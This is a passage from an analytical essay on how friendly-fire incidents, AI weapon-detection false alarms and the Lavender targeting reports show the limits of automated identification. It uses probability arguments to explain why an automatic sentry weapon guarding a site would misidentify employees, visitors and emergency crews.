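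McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis at MIT, re-examined the case with a method that looks for unsafe interactions between parts as well as broken parts. On this view, an accident usually happens when a controller's model of a process no longer matches the process. McCarthy's timeline shows that the aircraft's crew noted that the IFF switches were in the right position, while the battery on the ground received no reply. Both observations were correct, but neither crew could see what the other had observed.

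Like the Tornado's crew, an employee whose template has stopped working can't tell that identification is failing. Kim wouldn't notice that a scar or new glasses had pushed a similarity score below the threshold, and may have passed the last few cameras safely only because they weren't armed.

### The F/A-18 and the Defense Science Board

In April 2003 a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to the public summary of the Defense Science Board's 2005 report, Patriot batteries fired at two coalition aircraft, one classified as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The first was the Tornado, so the second must have been the F/A-18. The summary does not explain how a piloted aircraft came to resemble a ballistic missile, whether it replied to an IFF challenge, or how far the crew relied on the computer. The case shows that Patriot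 could mistake an aircraft for more than one kind of missile, but on its own it provides little evidence about IFF.

The Board was harsher about IFF in general. It found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war, and that many training exercises had already revealed the problem. It was puzzled that nobody had gathered enough support to fix it properly. The Board published no failure rate, so nobody can calculate *f* for the coalition's aircraft from the summary.

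It also found that the air defence systems shared much less information than people assumed. Patriot, the AWACS radar aircraft and the Aegis warships lacked the communication links and the means to tell whether two sensors were tracking the same object. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone". This matches the British finding about the battery that shot down ZG710.

The operating procedure was largely automatic, and training had taught operators to trust the software. The Board thought this suited a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a war in which nearly everything in the sky was friendly. It wanted operators to have more control and recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft.

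More human control would not have been enough to save ZG710, because a crew already made the final decision to fire. The crew also needed more information or more time. A safe corridor protects an aircraft even when its transponder is silent, as long as the battery's crew knows where the corridor is. A guarded site could likewise mark out paths on which its weapon never fires, but an intruder who found such a path would be safe on it too.

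In the third friendly-fire case in the Board's report, the roles were reversed, and an American aircrew fired on a Patriot battery that they believed to be an enemy missile system. Friendly forces on the ground also need a way to identify themselves, and an aircraft's transponder can't do it for them.

### Testing Mode 5

The American armed services later began replacing Mode 4 with Mode 5, each through its own programme. In June 2013 they tested the new equipment together off the US East Coast. According to DOT&E, American and allied aircraft flew 272 of 294 planned sorties, and many of the radios from different manufacturers worked with one another.

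Aegis and Patriot, the systems in this section's best-documented shootdowns, did less well. Aegis could not join the exercise on time because the published instructions for starting its Mode 5 interrogator were wrong. Both systems needed improvements before they could make full use of the lethal interrogation. Some command systems could not pass a Mode 5 identification directly to others over Link 16, the military data network, because the services had installed different versions of the message standard. One unit could therefore identify an aircraft as friendly but be unable to send that identification in a form another unit's computer could use.

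These results show which connections were weak in 2013, but they can't establish how well Mode 5 works today. The services were already planning software changes, according to DOT&E. The lethal interrogation can get a reply from a transponder in standby, but not from one that has lost power, and no software change can fix that.

### USS Gettysburg

Just before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy Super Hornets in the Red Sea. The first, an F/A-18F, was on its way to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman after refuelling other jets. Its two crew members saw the missile turn towards them, ejected before it hit, and survived. About a minute later, a second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other Super Hornet, whose pilot had switched on the afterburners to outrun it.

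TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes extensively from the Navy's investigation. The cruiser's crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group attacking the ships that night. The carrier group had launched its first strikes on Yemen hours before, and the Houthis had responded earlier than the crew expected.

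The IFF equipment had been failing intermittently for some time. Crew members described "stale IFF video", presumably old replies that stayed on the screen after the aircraft had moved. At other times, Mode 5 replies did not appear, or IFF data did not match the network that combines several ships' radar tracks. The cruiser had also lost its Link 16 connection many times in the preceding days and hours. Link 16 can carry an aircraft's own report of its position and identity, so the ship had trouble with both of its main electronic means of recognising friendly aircraft.

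The people on watch during the shooting did not know that the IFF system wasn't working. Others on the ship had seen its faults, but nobody had properly reported them up the chain of command. Stale video may be more dangerous than a blank screen because viewers can mistake it for current information. An armed gate could have the same fault if its cameras froze on the last clear image while people kept walking past.

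Other sources of information were weak too. The cruiser Gettysburg had reduced its main radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and had restored it only shortly before the shooting. A radar aircraft overhead also had problems. The cruiser and the carrier gave pilots conflicting information, and calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. The Gettysburg had sailed with the carrier group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. It had not helped plan the strikes on Yemen, although it was in charge of the group's air defence.

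The investigators held the cruiser's captain responsible despite the faulty equipment, and found that his decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him. They wrote that he had lost awareness of the situation, that his team could not help him regain it, and that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the mistake. The Navy replaced him a little over a month later. In this account, the captain decided to fire based on a faulty picture of the situation, although Aegis can also fire automatically.

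Public summaries of the case emphasise different causes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites a lack of joint training, "forceful backup" on the cruiser and cohesion in the group. Its short summary does not mention IFF or Link 16. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) blames both rushed training and failed equipment, which fits the passages TWZ quotes. Someone who read only the press release would conclude that better training could solve the problem.

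The repairs suggest that the IFF fault was widespread. A Navy officer told reporters that it was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected the fleet broadly. The Navy said that since the incident it had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, of which IFF was one, and had started 15 training initiatives. A fault shared by many ships can cause the same error on all of them, so comparing them would not reveal it. The same would be true of a fault in face recognition software if a hundred gates ran the same version.

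### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

At about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war between the United States and Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. In its official statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses". It said the incident happened during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, that Kuwait had acknowledged it, and that the cause was under investigation.

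The statement did not specify what had fired, and many people at first assumed it was a ground-based missile battery. Two days later the Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with initial reports, attributed all three losses to a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 that had launched three missiles. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) mentions a similar report in Air & Space Forces Magazine, also from unnamed sources. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) could not independently confirm the story. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026), a CENTCOM spokesman declined to say whether Kuwaiti aircraft were involved.

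Later evidence supports the press account but does not settle it. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that specialists who analysed images of the incident concluded that a missile from an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the jets. Valduga also cites Congressional Research Service figures that attribute three of the campaign's four F-15E losses to friendly fire. In late September 2026 there was still no full public explanation of the mistaken identification, and neither government appears to have published an investigation.

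It is unknown whether IFF failed. NDTV reported that it was unclear whether the American jets had their transponders on. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he found the incident perplexing because a pilot on an air defence mission should first send an IFF challenge. He added that silence alone would not have justified shooting, since the jets would also have had to show hostile intent. If the press account is right, a pilot decided to fire at aircraft that were hard to mistake for Iranian ones. The public evidence does not show what the pilot's instruments displayed.

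The mood in Kuwait may have contributed to the shootdown. The previous morning, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at the port of Shuaiba. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) describes a US Army review that found radar had not detected the drone. Loudspeakers had announced an all-clear about 20 minutes before it struck. The shootdown came about 21 hours after the drone strike, though some early press reports presented the two as almost simultaneous. A missed attack gives crews good reason to expect another, and may make them accept weaker evidence of a threat. There is no published testimony that this happened to the Kuwaiti pilot.

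The Daily Beast reports that angry residents confronted one of the Americans who had parachuted to safety, apparently because they took him for an Iranian. He had just lost the aircraft that carried his transponder. Similarly, someone who escapes from a burning building at Kim's site might have left their badge and phone inside, and their face might no longer be recognisable.

Another American loss came on 4 December 2026, when an F-16 went down off Oman. Its pilot survived. Gordon (2026), in *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran*, cites people familiar with the initial review who believed that another American fighter had shot it down. CENTCOM said only that it was investigating. Tiền Phong's *Iran nói máy bay F-16 Mỹ bị chính lực lượng Mỹ bắn* quotes a retired Romanian naval officer who thought friendly fire very unlikely, because American aircraft always have one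 another's positions. His confidence may be justified in this case, but his argument doesn't hold in general, because the Gettysburg investigation found that the data links that share those positions had repeatedly dropped out.

### A drone that came back

Small drones often look alike, and many have no transponder. Новини Донбасу, a Ukrainian news site, reports that a Ukrainian crew used interceptor drones to shoot down a friendly Switchblade 600 attack drone after mistaking it for a Russian V2U. The site's source is Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military communications, who published a video of the incident.

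According to Beskrestnov, Ukrainian jamming had cut the Switchblade's control link while the drone was flying to an important target. It flew back to a reserve point and circled near Ukrainian positions. The monitoring system marked it as hostile, and the interceptor crew attacked it. The drone had behaved as designed after losing its link, the jamming had worked, and the crew had acted on the hostile label. The mistake happened because nobody connected the drone's odd behaviour with Ukrainian jamming.

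Beskrestnov says pilots have only seconds to identify a target while commanders demand immediate results. He expects such incidents to become more common unless forces introduce a reliable way for drones to identify themselves. He also says Ukrainian crews have destroyed other friendly drones worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, but he gives no count, so the single detailed case can't show how often this happens.

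Something similar could happen during a fire drill if the site's own alarm sends employees through an unfamiliar door into a restricted yard, making their behaviour look suspicious. A weapon would need data about the alarm to classify their movements correctly.

A full transponder can be too heavy or expensive for a small drone. *Integrated sensing, communications, and identification for low-altitude economy* (Zeng, Wang and Liang, 2026) reviews a lighter alternative for civilian airspace, a tag that serves as an "electronic license plate". The tag reflects an incoming radio signal and adds its code to the reflection, so it needs far less power than a transmitter. This could prevent some silences like the one that led to the deaths of ZG710's crew. It would not help if the receiver was faulty or had an outdated list of codes. According to the paper, most current designs still treat identification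 as a separate module from radar and communications.

### Radio tags for the staff

A site could give each of its 2,000 employees a radio tag that answers a coded challenge, and treat a person as unknown only if the tag is silent and the cameras also fail to recognise the face. Suppose the tag fails once in 100 passes and face recognition once in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both would fail on the same pass once in 100,000 passes. The system would then fail to recognise a friendly person about 29 times a year, compared with 2,920 times for the cameras alone.

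The failures would often have the same cause. Before cleaning up a chemical spill, workers may leave their clothes and tags in a locker and put on suits that hide their faces. If this happens on only one pass in 10,000, it adds 292 double failures a year, ten times as many as independent failures would cause.

The RAF's remedies suggest how to find some of these failures early. An unarmed reader outside the weapon's range could challenge every tag, photograph every face and show the person whether both checks succeeded. Kim could then replace a dead battery or enrol again before going further. The tag could also vibrate when its power ran low, just as the Tornado's cockpit should have shown a warning. Neither measure would help if the tag broke later, inside the plant.

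## Treating a person who is not on the list as a threat

Tags and cameras can reduce the number of employees a system fails to recognise, but a visitor has neither a tag nor a template. A weapon that fires on anyone it doesn't recognise would treat every visitor as an attacker. Most attackers are missing from the staff list, but so are visitors, so a person's absence from it doesn't show that they are probably an attacker.

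A company can apply a similar rule to its computer network with little harm by blocking every laptop that isn't on an allowlist. The laptop may belong to a thief or to a consultant with a new machine, but blocking is acceptable for both because the consultant can call the help desk. Nobody has to find out first who is trying to connect. Shooting is acceptable at most against an armed attacker, so someone or something must establish a person's intent before the weapon fires.

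An unrecognised person is an attacker only if they really are a stranger (here, anyone who is not on the list) and the stranger is hostile. If no attacker is on the staff and the system never mistakes a stranger for an employee, then

P(hostile | unrecognised) = P(stranger | unrecognised) × P(hostile | stranger)

Suppose ten harmless strangers a day, or 3,650 a year, come to Kim's site, along with one intruder a year. The system also fails to recognise an employee 2,920 times a year. About 56 per cent of the people it doesn't recognise are then strangers, but only one stranger in 3,651 is hostile. If the system recognised every employee, everyone it didn't recognise would be a stranger, but the weapon would still fire on ten harmless people a day.

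### People who were never enrolled

A site can enrol some strangers in advance. Reception can register a visitor who has an appointment, but a delivery company may send a different driver from the one registered. Firefighters are harder to enrol. The site could register the local brigade, but a large fire brings crews from other towns and may also cut the power to the desk that would enrol them. Nobody would think to enrol a child from a nearby estate who climbs the fence to fetch a ball.

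*AFRL Demonstrates Robotic Perimeter Security System* (Burnette, 2008) describes a 20-day experiment at a US air base in New Mexico with the Defender, a patrol robot that airmen operated remotely and that could in principle apply deadly force. When a buried sensor raised an alarm, the airmen sent the robot to look and used its radio to order the person to stop and identify himself. In one of the three scenarios, the person was a harmless local citizen. In another, the airmen intercepted and "neutralized" a hostile intruder. Because these were exercises, they don't show how often harmless people set off alarms, but they show that the base took the possibility seriously enough to practise for it.

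### A classifier with only two answers

A designer might train software to tell harmless strangers from attackers using examples of each. If the only possible labels are "friend" and "threat", the software must give one of them even to a person unlike anyone in its training data, and it can do so with high confidence.

Suppose engineers use just two measurements, a person's speed *v* in metres per second and the length *L* in centimetres of whatever the person carries. The training data contain employees walking with small bags, and actors who play attackers and run with rifles. Training produces a score and a formula that turns the score into a probability:

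*z* = 2(*v* − 2.2) + 0.05(*L* − 50)

P(threat) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

| Person | Speed (m/s) | Object (cm) | *z* | P(threat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical employee in the training data | 1.4 | 20 | −3.1 | 4.3% |
| Typical actor in the training data | 3.0 | 80 | 3.1 | 95.7% |
| Paramedic running with a stretcher | 3.0 | 200 | 9.1 | 99.99% |
| Lost child with empty hands | 0.8 | 0 | −5.3 | 0.5% |
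| Intruder crawling with a hidden pistol | 0.3 | 0 | −6.3 | 0.2% |

The classifier gives the paramedic a higher probability of being an attacker than it gives a typical attacker from its own training data. The score measures how far a person is from the line between the two groups, so it keeps rising as the carried object gets longer, even when no attacker ever carried anything like it. The same fault gives the crawling intruder a lower threat score than an ordinary employee. The two probabilities must also add up to 100 per cent, so the classifier cannot assign any probability to "neither".

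Open-set recognition adds a check on whether the person resembles either group at all. Suppose the actors' rifles varied in length with a standard deviation of 15 centimetres. The stretcher is then eight standard deviations longer than the average rifle, and further still from anything the employees carried. A rule that labels anyone beyond four standard deviations "unknown" would cover whoever carries the stretcher, and also an electrician with a three-metre ladder. A stricter limit detects more strangers but also labels more employees "unknown", and the label protects people only if the weapon does not fire on those who receive it.

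The face tests described earlier show both sides of this trade-off. FarSight, the long-range system tested in 2025, would report about 990 of 1,000 strangers and 449 of 1,000 employees as not on the list if their faces were visible. Results are much better with close-up photographs, such as those in the *BioBind* test of 2026. Neither test measured the error rate for unfamiliar equipment or behaviour, such as people running with a stretcher.

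Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a sales presentation from October 2020 in which an executive of a military sensor company was showing that an algorithm could tell military from civilian vehicles. In the same video, the algorithm marked a person walking in a car park and a tree as identical targets. The article also covers a report by Arthur Holland Michel for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, which argues that conditions in war always vary more than the data used to build and test a system. Soldiers could look out for an error that testing had revealed, such as a confusion between trees and people. But if an error first appeared in battle, such as an infrared sensor mistaking a cluster of hot radiators for people, they would have no reason to doubt the sensor until after the shooting.

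### Carried objects

Sensors detect shapes, materials and positions that weapons share with many harmless objects, so they can raise false alarms even when looking for a weapon in someone's hand, which seems to be the most direct sign of a threat. Baltimore's city school system uses walk-through scanners made by Evolv in 27 high schools. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, the scanners check 14,000 pupils each morning and raise an alert for roughly 30 per cent, or about 4,200, nearly always because of a laptop, a can or a drink container. The schools reported finding no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one.

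If 30 per cent of harmless pupils set off the scanner, an alert has a likelihood ratio of at most 3.3, even if the scanner detects every gun. The real ratio is probably lower, because US regulators alleged that the scanners had failed to detect some weapons in schools. An alert is a reasonable basis for opening a bag, which takes a moment.

Camera systems look for guns that are already visible. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* reports that one, ZeroEyes, flagged a pupil's clarinet as a gun, and the school went into lockdown. Another, Omnilert, gave no warning of the handgun that a pupil used to kill a schoolmate in Nashville in January 2025. Omnilert said the gun had not been visible to the cameras. A survivor is suing over the failure.

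### The alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, Omnilert flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been eating a bag of Doritos outside the school with friends after football practice. He told The Baltimore Banner that police officers pulled up minutes later, pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him.

Omnilert's software searches images from the district's cameras for guns. A member of the company's monitoring team thought the flagged image showed a gun and passed it on. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official times. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06 two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the school's principal reported the alert to a police officer assigned to the school, who called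 the local station. The first patrol arrived at 7:23, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon.

School officials said the principal did not know the alert had been cancelled. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. The principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the picture on a phone, which could have hidden the cancellation message. She told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds. Fifteen people had received the original alert, ten of them in the police department.

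The explanations of what triggered the alert don't quite agree. Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way Allen held it. The inspector general's report attributed the alert to the movement, position and angle of his hand, which was near his hip and held an "unidentified item" that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. The district had told parents that all alerts are based on objects. Allen, who saw the image, said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert and the inspector general both cited the way he held the object, and people hold phones, keys and wallets in much the same way.

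The inspector general found no bias in the alert and said the software does not consider race or sex. Allen's grandfather still believed race had played a part and asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been white. The finding about the software does not settle his question, because people made every decision after the alert.

Four pupils sued the district, the police and Omnilert in November 2026, and no court has yet ruled on their complaint. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the complaint alleges that the alert carried a confidence rating of 90 per cent and that officers handcuffed and searched all four. But CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* reports that police detained four and searched one.

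In October 2025 the district's superintendent said that the program "did what it was supposed to do", according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. A year later Omnilert apologised to the pupils. In a statement to WMAR-2 News for *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, the company defended using a sensitive detector, because missing a real gun would be worse, and said that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled. This defence is reasonable when a person reviews the picture. If the same alert had triggered an automatic gun, it could have fired at 7:04, before the officials started their review.

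The inspector general found that fewer than 1 per cent of several thousand alerts had required a call to the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit counts the other 99 per cent as false positives. Some of those alerts may have shown toy guns, in which case the software recognised the shape correctly but there was no danger. The pupils' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. Across the inspector general's count of 9,500 cameras, that would be about one per camera every two years, so a buyer who tested one camera for a month would probably see none.

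### Place and movement

According to the lawsuit, one of the officers at Kenwood thanked the boys for not running, because running would have been a real problem. Running is weak evidence of guilt when armed people have just arrived, since frightened innocent people run too. Staying in one place is also weak evidence, since a scout planning an attack may linger by a fence for ten minutes, and so may a driver looking for the delivery entrance.

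The meaning of a movement also depends on what else is happening. In the fire drill described earlier, a parent who works at the site may run back towards the nursery while everyone else leaves, and software trained on ordinary days would classify hundreds of people as behaving abnormally at once.

A person's position is equally hard to interpret without knowing how they got there. A walker following an old map, an employee who climbed out of a window to escape smoke, and a saboteur could all be in the same part of the perimeter strip.

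### Failure to answer a challenge

A system could ask strangers for an access code, as the SGR-A1 sentry gun reportedly does. But harmless strangers have never received the code, so they will fail to give it about as often as attackers do. Among strangers, failing to give the code therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and can't show that someone is hostile. The code can still help an employee whom the cameras have failed to recognise.

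An order such as "stop where you are" works better because people can obey it without prior knowledge. Suppose 90 per cent of harmless strangers and 30 per cent of attackers stop. Attackers are then seven times as likely as harmless strangers to keep walking (a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.1). With 3,650 harmless strangers and one attacker a year, an average of 365 harmless people and 0.7 attackers would keep walking each year. The odds that a person who keeps walking is hostile would be about 1 to 520.

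People who cannot hear, understand or follow the order would be overrepresented among the tenth of strangers who fail to stop. A deaf person would not hear a spoken order however often it was repeated, though a flashing sign might help. A foreign lorry driver may hear the order but not understand it, and walk closer to ask. Someone with a head injury may be unable to respond, and a small child may run from the loudspeaker. Recording the order in four languages would help more of the drivers, but it would not help anyone who is unconscious.

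A system can also fail to recognize a correct spoken answer. Wind or engine noise can drown out a voice, a breathing mask can muffle it, and stress can change it. The system may then treat an employee who gives the right code through a respirator the same way as a stranger who gives no code.

### Association and the Lavender system

Militaries also judge people by their contacts. The most detailed public account of a machine reportedly doing this concerns Lavender, which Israel's army used in Gaza. Lavender reportedly inferred that people were hostile from their similarity and links to others. Because it marked people to attack, it was the opposite of a whitelist and provides no direct evidence about how systems recognize staff.

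*‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a program that learned the characteristics of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to one. A 2021 book, which the magazine attributes to the commander of an Israeli intelligence unit, says such a machine could use features like sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

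According to the officers, the army first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its results by hand and found that 90 per cent of those marked were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining why Lavender had marked each person or the underlying intelligence. At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people.

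If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of those people were marked wrongly. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so wrongly marking roughly one unaffiliated resident in 600 would be enough to make one entry in ten wrong. The true number could differ considerably. If the staff had checked 300 results, for example, chance alone would leave a plausible range of 7 to 14 per cent. The officers also said the army lowered the threshold on days when it ran short of targets. People added on those days had weaker ratings, so an error rate measured at a higher threshold would probably be too low for them.

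The category was vague. One source asked whether it included people who helped Hamas without a salary or people who had left the organisation. Another said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. This would have taught the program to treat some civilian patterns of communication as signs of militancy. The sources also described errors involving police officers, militants' relatives and people who shared a name and nickname with a militant.

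Phones caused most of the mistakes, according to a senior officer whom the magazine calls B. A militant might give his phone to his son, his older brother or an unrelated man, and the army would bomb the new owner at home with his family. Another source said that Palestinians changed phones all the time during the war. Records linking numbers to people went out of date, as employee badge records do, but these could mark an innocent person for attack.

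B. said he spent about 20 seconds checking each target, and only to confirm that it was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. He often did this by listening to the person's voice. The check could reveal that a phone had passed to a man's wife, but not that it had passed to his brother. The sources said the army often struck the marked men in their homes at night, and for a time accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Most of the people at risk from a wrong entry were therefore not on Lavender's list.

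The Israeli military rejected this account. It told the magazine that it does not use artificial intelligence to incriminate people, that such programs are only auxiliary tools, and that an analyst must independently verify each target under its directives and international law. It denied that a kill list existed and said that officers assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* cites the military's reply to the Guardian that Lavender is a database rather than a system that identifies militants.

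A 2023 lecture by the head of a military intelligence unit's AI centre supports the description of the technology. He described a system that ranks people by how closely they resemble known militants, with a threshold that officers set, and he insisted that people make the decisions. The lecture is strong evidence that such a tool existed, but it can't show how carefully officers checked its results during the war. The claims about checking come from the six officers, and the public has no records to test their figures against.

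The sources also differ on timing. One officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war, although the sources dated the approval of Lavender's lists to about two weeks in. The reporter Yuval Abraham said in a later +972 Magazine podcast, *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, that checking whether the target was male remained the only check for many months. Not all of the sources objected to the method. B. had more trust in it than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days before, and another officer thought its errors were acceptable in wartime.

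An office could make a similar mistake about association on a smaller scale if a dismissed employee made threats and its software flagged everyone who had often phoned him or shared his car. Most of them would be former colleagues, and the person who had been given his old desk phone might score highest.

### Several cues at once

A designer might accept that each cue is weak evidence of hostility but hope that several together are strong evidence. Suppose the system assigns likelihood ratios of 5 for being at the fence, 10 for carrying a metal tool, 4 for running, 7 for ignoring an order and 3 for arriving with other strangers. Their product is 4,200. If one stranger in 3,651 is hostile, the five cues together would raise the odds of hostility from 1:3,650 to slightly better than even.

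A fire crew would show all five cues. Firefighters arrive together, run to the fence with axes and can't hear a loudspeaker through their masks and the noise of the engine. Multiplication is valid only if the cues are independent among harmless people, but here the fire causes all of them. If ten of the year's 3,650 harmless visits are by emergency crews like this one, and the one attacker also shows all five cues, the odds that a visit with all five cues is an attack are no better than 1 to 10. More sensors would not correct the calculation unless one of them detected the fire.

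### Presence in a sealed zone

Defenders of automatic sentry guns have a stronger case in places where nobody has any reason to be. Two fences around a strip of ground, with lighting and warnings in several languages, will keep out almost all harmless people, so presence alone becomes evidence of hostility. According to Military Periscope, the SGR-A1 works on this basis in the Korean demilitarized zone. This rule reverses the legal presumption that a person of doubtful status in an armed conflict is a civilian.

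The strength of the evidence depends on how many harmless people still get in for each attacker, and a fence keeps out some of both. Suppose 1,000 harmless people and one attacker would cross the open ground in a year. A fence that stops 999 of the harmless people and half of all attackers lets in one harmless person a year and one attacker every two years. A person who gets in is still twice as likely to be harmless as hostile.

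A site could test its fence by counting entries with unarmed sensors. If a year passes without a harmless entry, the true rate could still be as high as three a year, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If there is one attacker a year, a person in the strip is at least 99 per cent likely to be hostile only if harmless people enter no more than once in 99 years. Demonstrating a rate that low would take about 300 years without a harmless entry. Several sites could pool their records to shorten the wait, but the rate of harmless entries in a desert is a poor guide to the rate beside a school.

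Harmless people who enter a sealed zone often have a good reason that the rule doesn't account for. Patrols and repair crews work there. North Korean soldiers have crossed the demilitarized zone to defect, and a soldier who comes to surrender may wear an enemy uniform. The crew of a damaged aircraft may parachute into a sealed zone. Emergencies can also leave a zone unsealed, because rescuers cut fences and staff escape through the nearest gap.

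The argument for treating an unlisted person as a threat is strongest for a small closed space that takes time and tools to enter, such as a vault behind a steel door. Cutting through the door is much better evidence of hostile intent than being inside afterwards, because people seldom do it by accident. However, a fire crew searching for a trapped worker might cut through it too. The time needed to cut the door also weakens the case for letting the system fire automatically, because a guard can check the camera and respond before the door gives way.

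## Impostors, and control over the list

A site could spare more harmless strangers by widening its whitelist. It could enrol every firefighter in the region and set the weapon to hold fire on anyone in a fire helmet, but then an attacker could avoid being shot by wearing one. Attackers have a reason to steal or copy anything that identifies a friend, such as a badge, a uniform or a face. They have more reason to do so at an armed site than at a locked door, because the disguise also keeps them alive.

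A mark also becomes weaker evidence once attackers copy it. Suppose 90 per cent of firefighters and one attacker in 1,000 wear a fire helmet. Seeing a helmet then divides the odds that the wearer is an attacker rather than a firefighter by 900. If 30 per cent of attackers start wearing helmets, it divides those odds by only three. The site's operators will then want a stricter check, which real firefighters will also have to pass.

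### After an impostor attacks

On 29 March 2003, two men in civilian clothes set off a car bomb at a US Army checkpoint near Najaf, Iraq, and killed four soldiers, according to DW's *Suicide Attack Claims Four Soldiers* (2003). Two days later, American soldiers near the same city fired on a van full of women and children after it did not stop at a checkpoint. U.S. Central Command's *Checkpoint Incident Results in Fatalities* (2003) reported that seven people died and that the van had ignored warning shots. A Washington Post reporter at the scene counted ten dead and heard a captain rebuke his soldiers for firing the warning shots too late, according to PBS NewsHour's *Iraqi Civillian Casualties Result From Incidents At Checkpoints* (2003).

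American generals said the rules for opening fire had not changed, but soldiers at checkpoints were on heightened alert. A military spokesman quoted by SpaceDaily conceded that they could be "a little jumpy" after the bombing. The case shows that soldiers can grow more suspicious while the written rules they apply stay the same. It does not prove that the bombing made them readier to shoot, since they might have fired on the van anyway.

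The Israeli army's inquiry into the deaths of three hostages in Gaza, *The Findings of the Investigation into the Circumstances of the Deaths* (IDF, 2023), provides stronger evidence. On 10 December 2023, soldiers heard cries of "help" and "hostages" in Hebrew from a building and suspected an ambush, because militants had used such tricks before. The hostages were real, and a camera on an army dog had recorded their voices. Four days later a drone filmed signs reading "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages", but the army suspected a trap because barrels like those found in booby-trapped areas stood nearby.

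On 15 December the three men approached Israeli troops without shirts, and one of them waved a white flag. A soldier killed two of them because, DW reported, he thought they were luring him into a trap. The third man fled and later called for help in Hebrew. The battalion commander ordered his troops to hold fire and told the man to come out, but two soldiers who could not hear the order over the noise of a tank shot him dead. The chief of staff concluded that the soldiers should have confirmed who the men were before firing, because the men had not moved threateningly.

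In both cases, people who had deceived nobody suffered because of the earlier deception. Humans made those decisions, but the owners of an automatic weapon would be under similar pressure after an impostor's attack. To act on it, they would have to change a setting, which leaves a record, whereas a soldier's nervousness does not. However, the new setting could apply at every gate at once and stay in force long after a nervous soldier would have calmed down.

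### One site, two thresholds

Suppose an impostor gets past the cameras at Kim's site, and the next day the owners raise the face-match threshold from 0.50 to 0.56. Every employee's scores follow the bell curve used earlier for Kim, with an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.06. Impostors score 0.44 on average, with the same standard deviation, and one comes to the site each year.

| | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.56 |
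|---|---|---|
| Employee not recognised | 1 pass in 2,300 | 1 pass in 100 |
| Failed recognitions of employees a year | about 1,300 | about 28,700 |
| Employees who fail at least once a year | about 930 of 2,000 | practically all |
| Impostors accepted | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Likelihood ratio of a failed match | about 2,000 | about 100 |

The stricter threshold stops one more impostor about every seven years, but over that time it also causes some 200,000 extra failures to recognize employees. At a locked door, each failure might take three minutes to sort out. Employees would then wait 10,000 hours in total, which owners might accept after a deadly attack. A weapon that fired at the first failure would kill almost the entire staff, each person after an average of about 25 days at work.

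Raising the threshold also makes a failed match about 20 times weaker as evidence of hostility. The owners should then be less willing to shoot at an unrecognised person, but they will probably be more willing because they have just suffered an attack.

The stricter column is realistic for ordinary software. Biometric Update reports that in a NIST test of border photographs, an algorithm from the company Iris ID failed to match 1.08 per cent of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in a million. The algorithm ranked 112th among more than 350.

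### Tower 22

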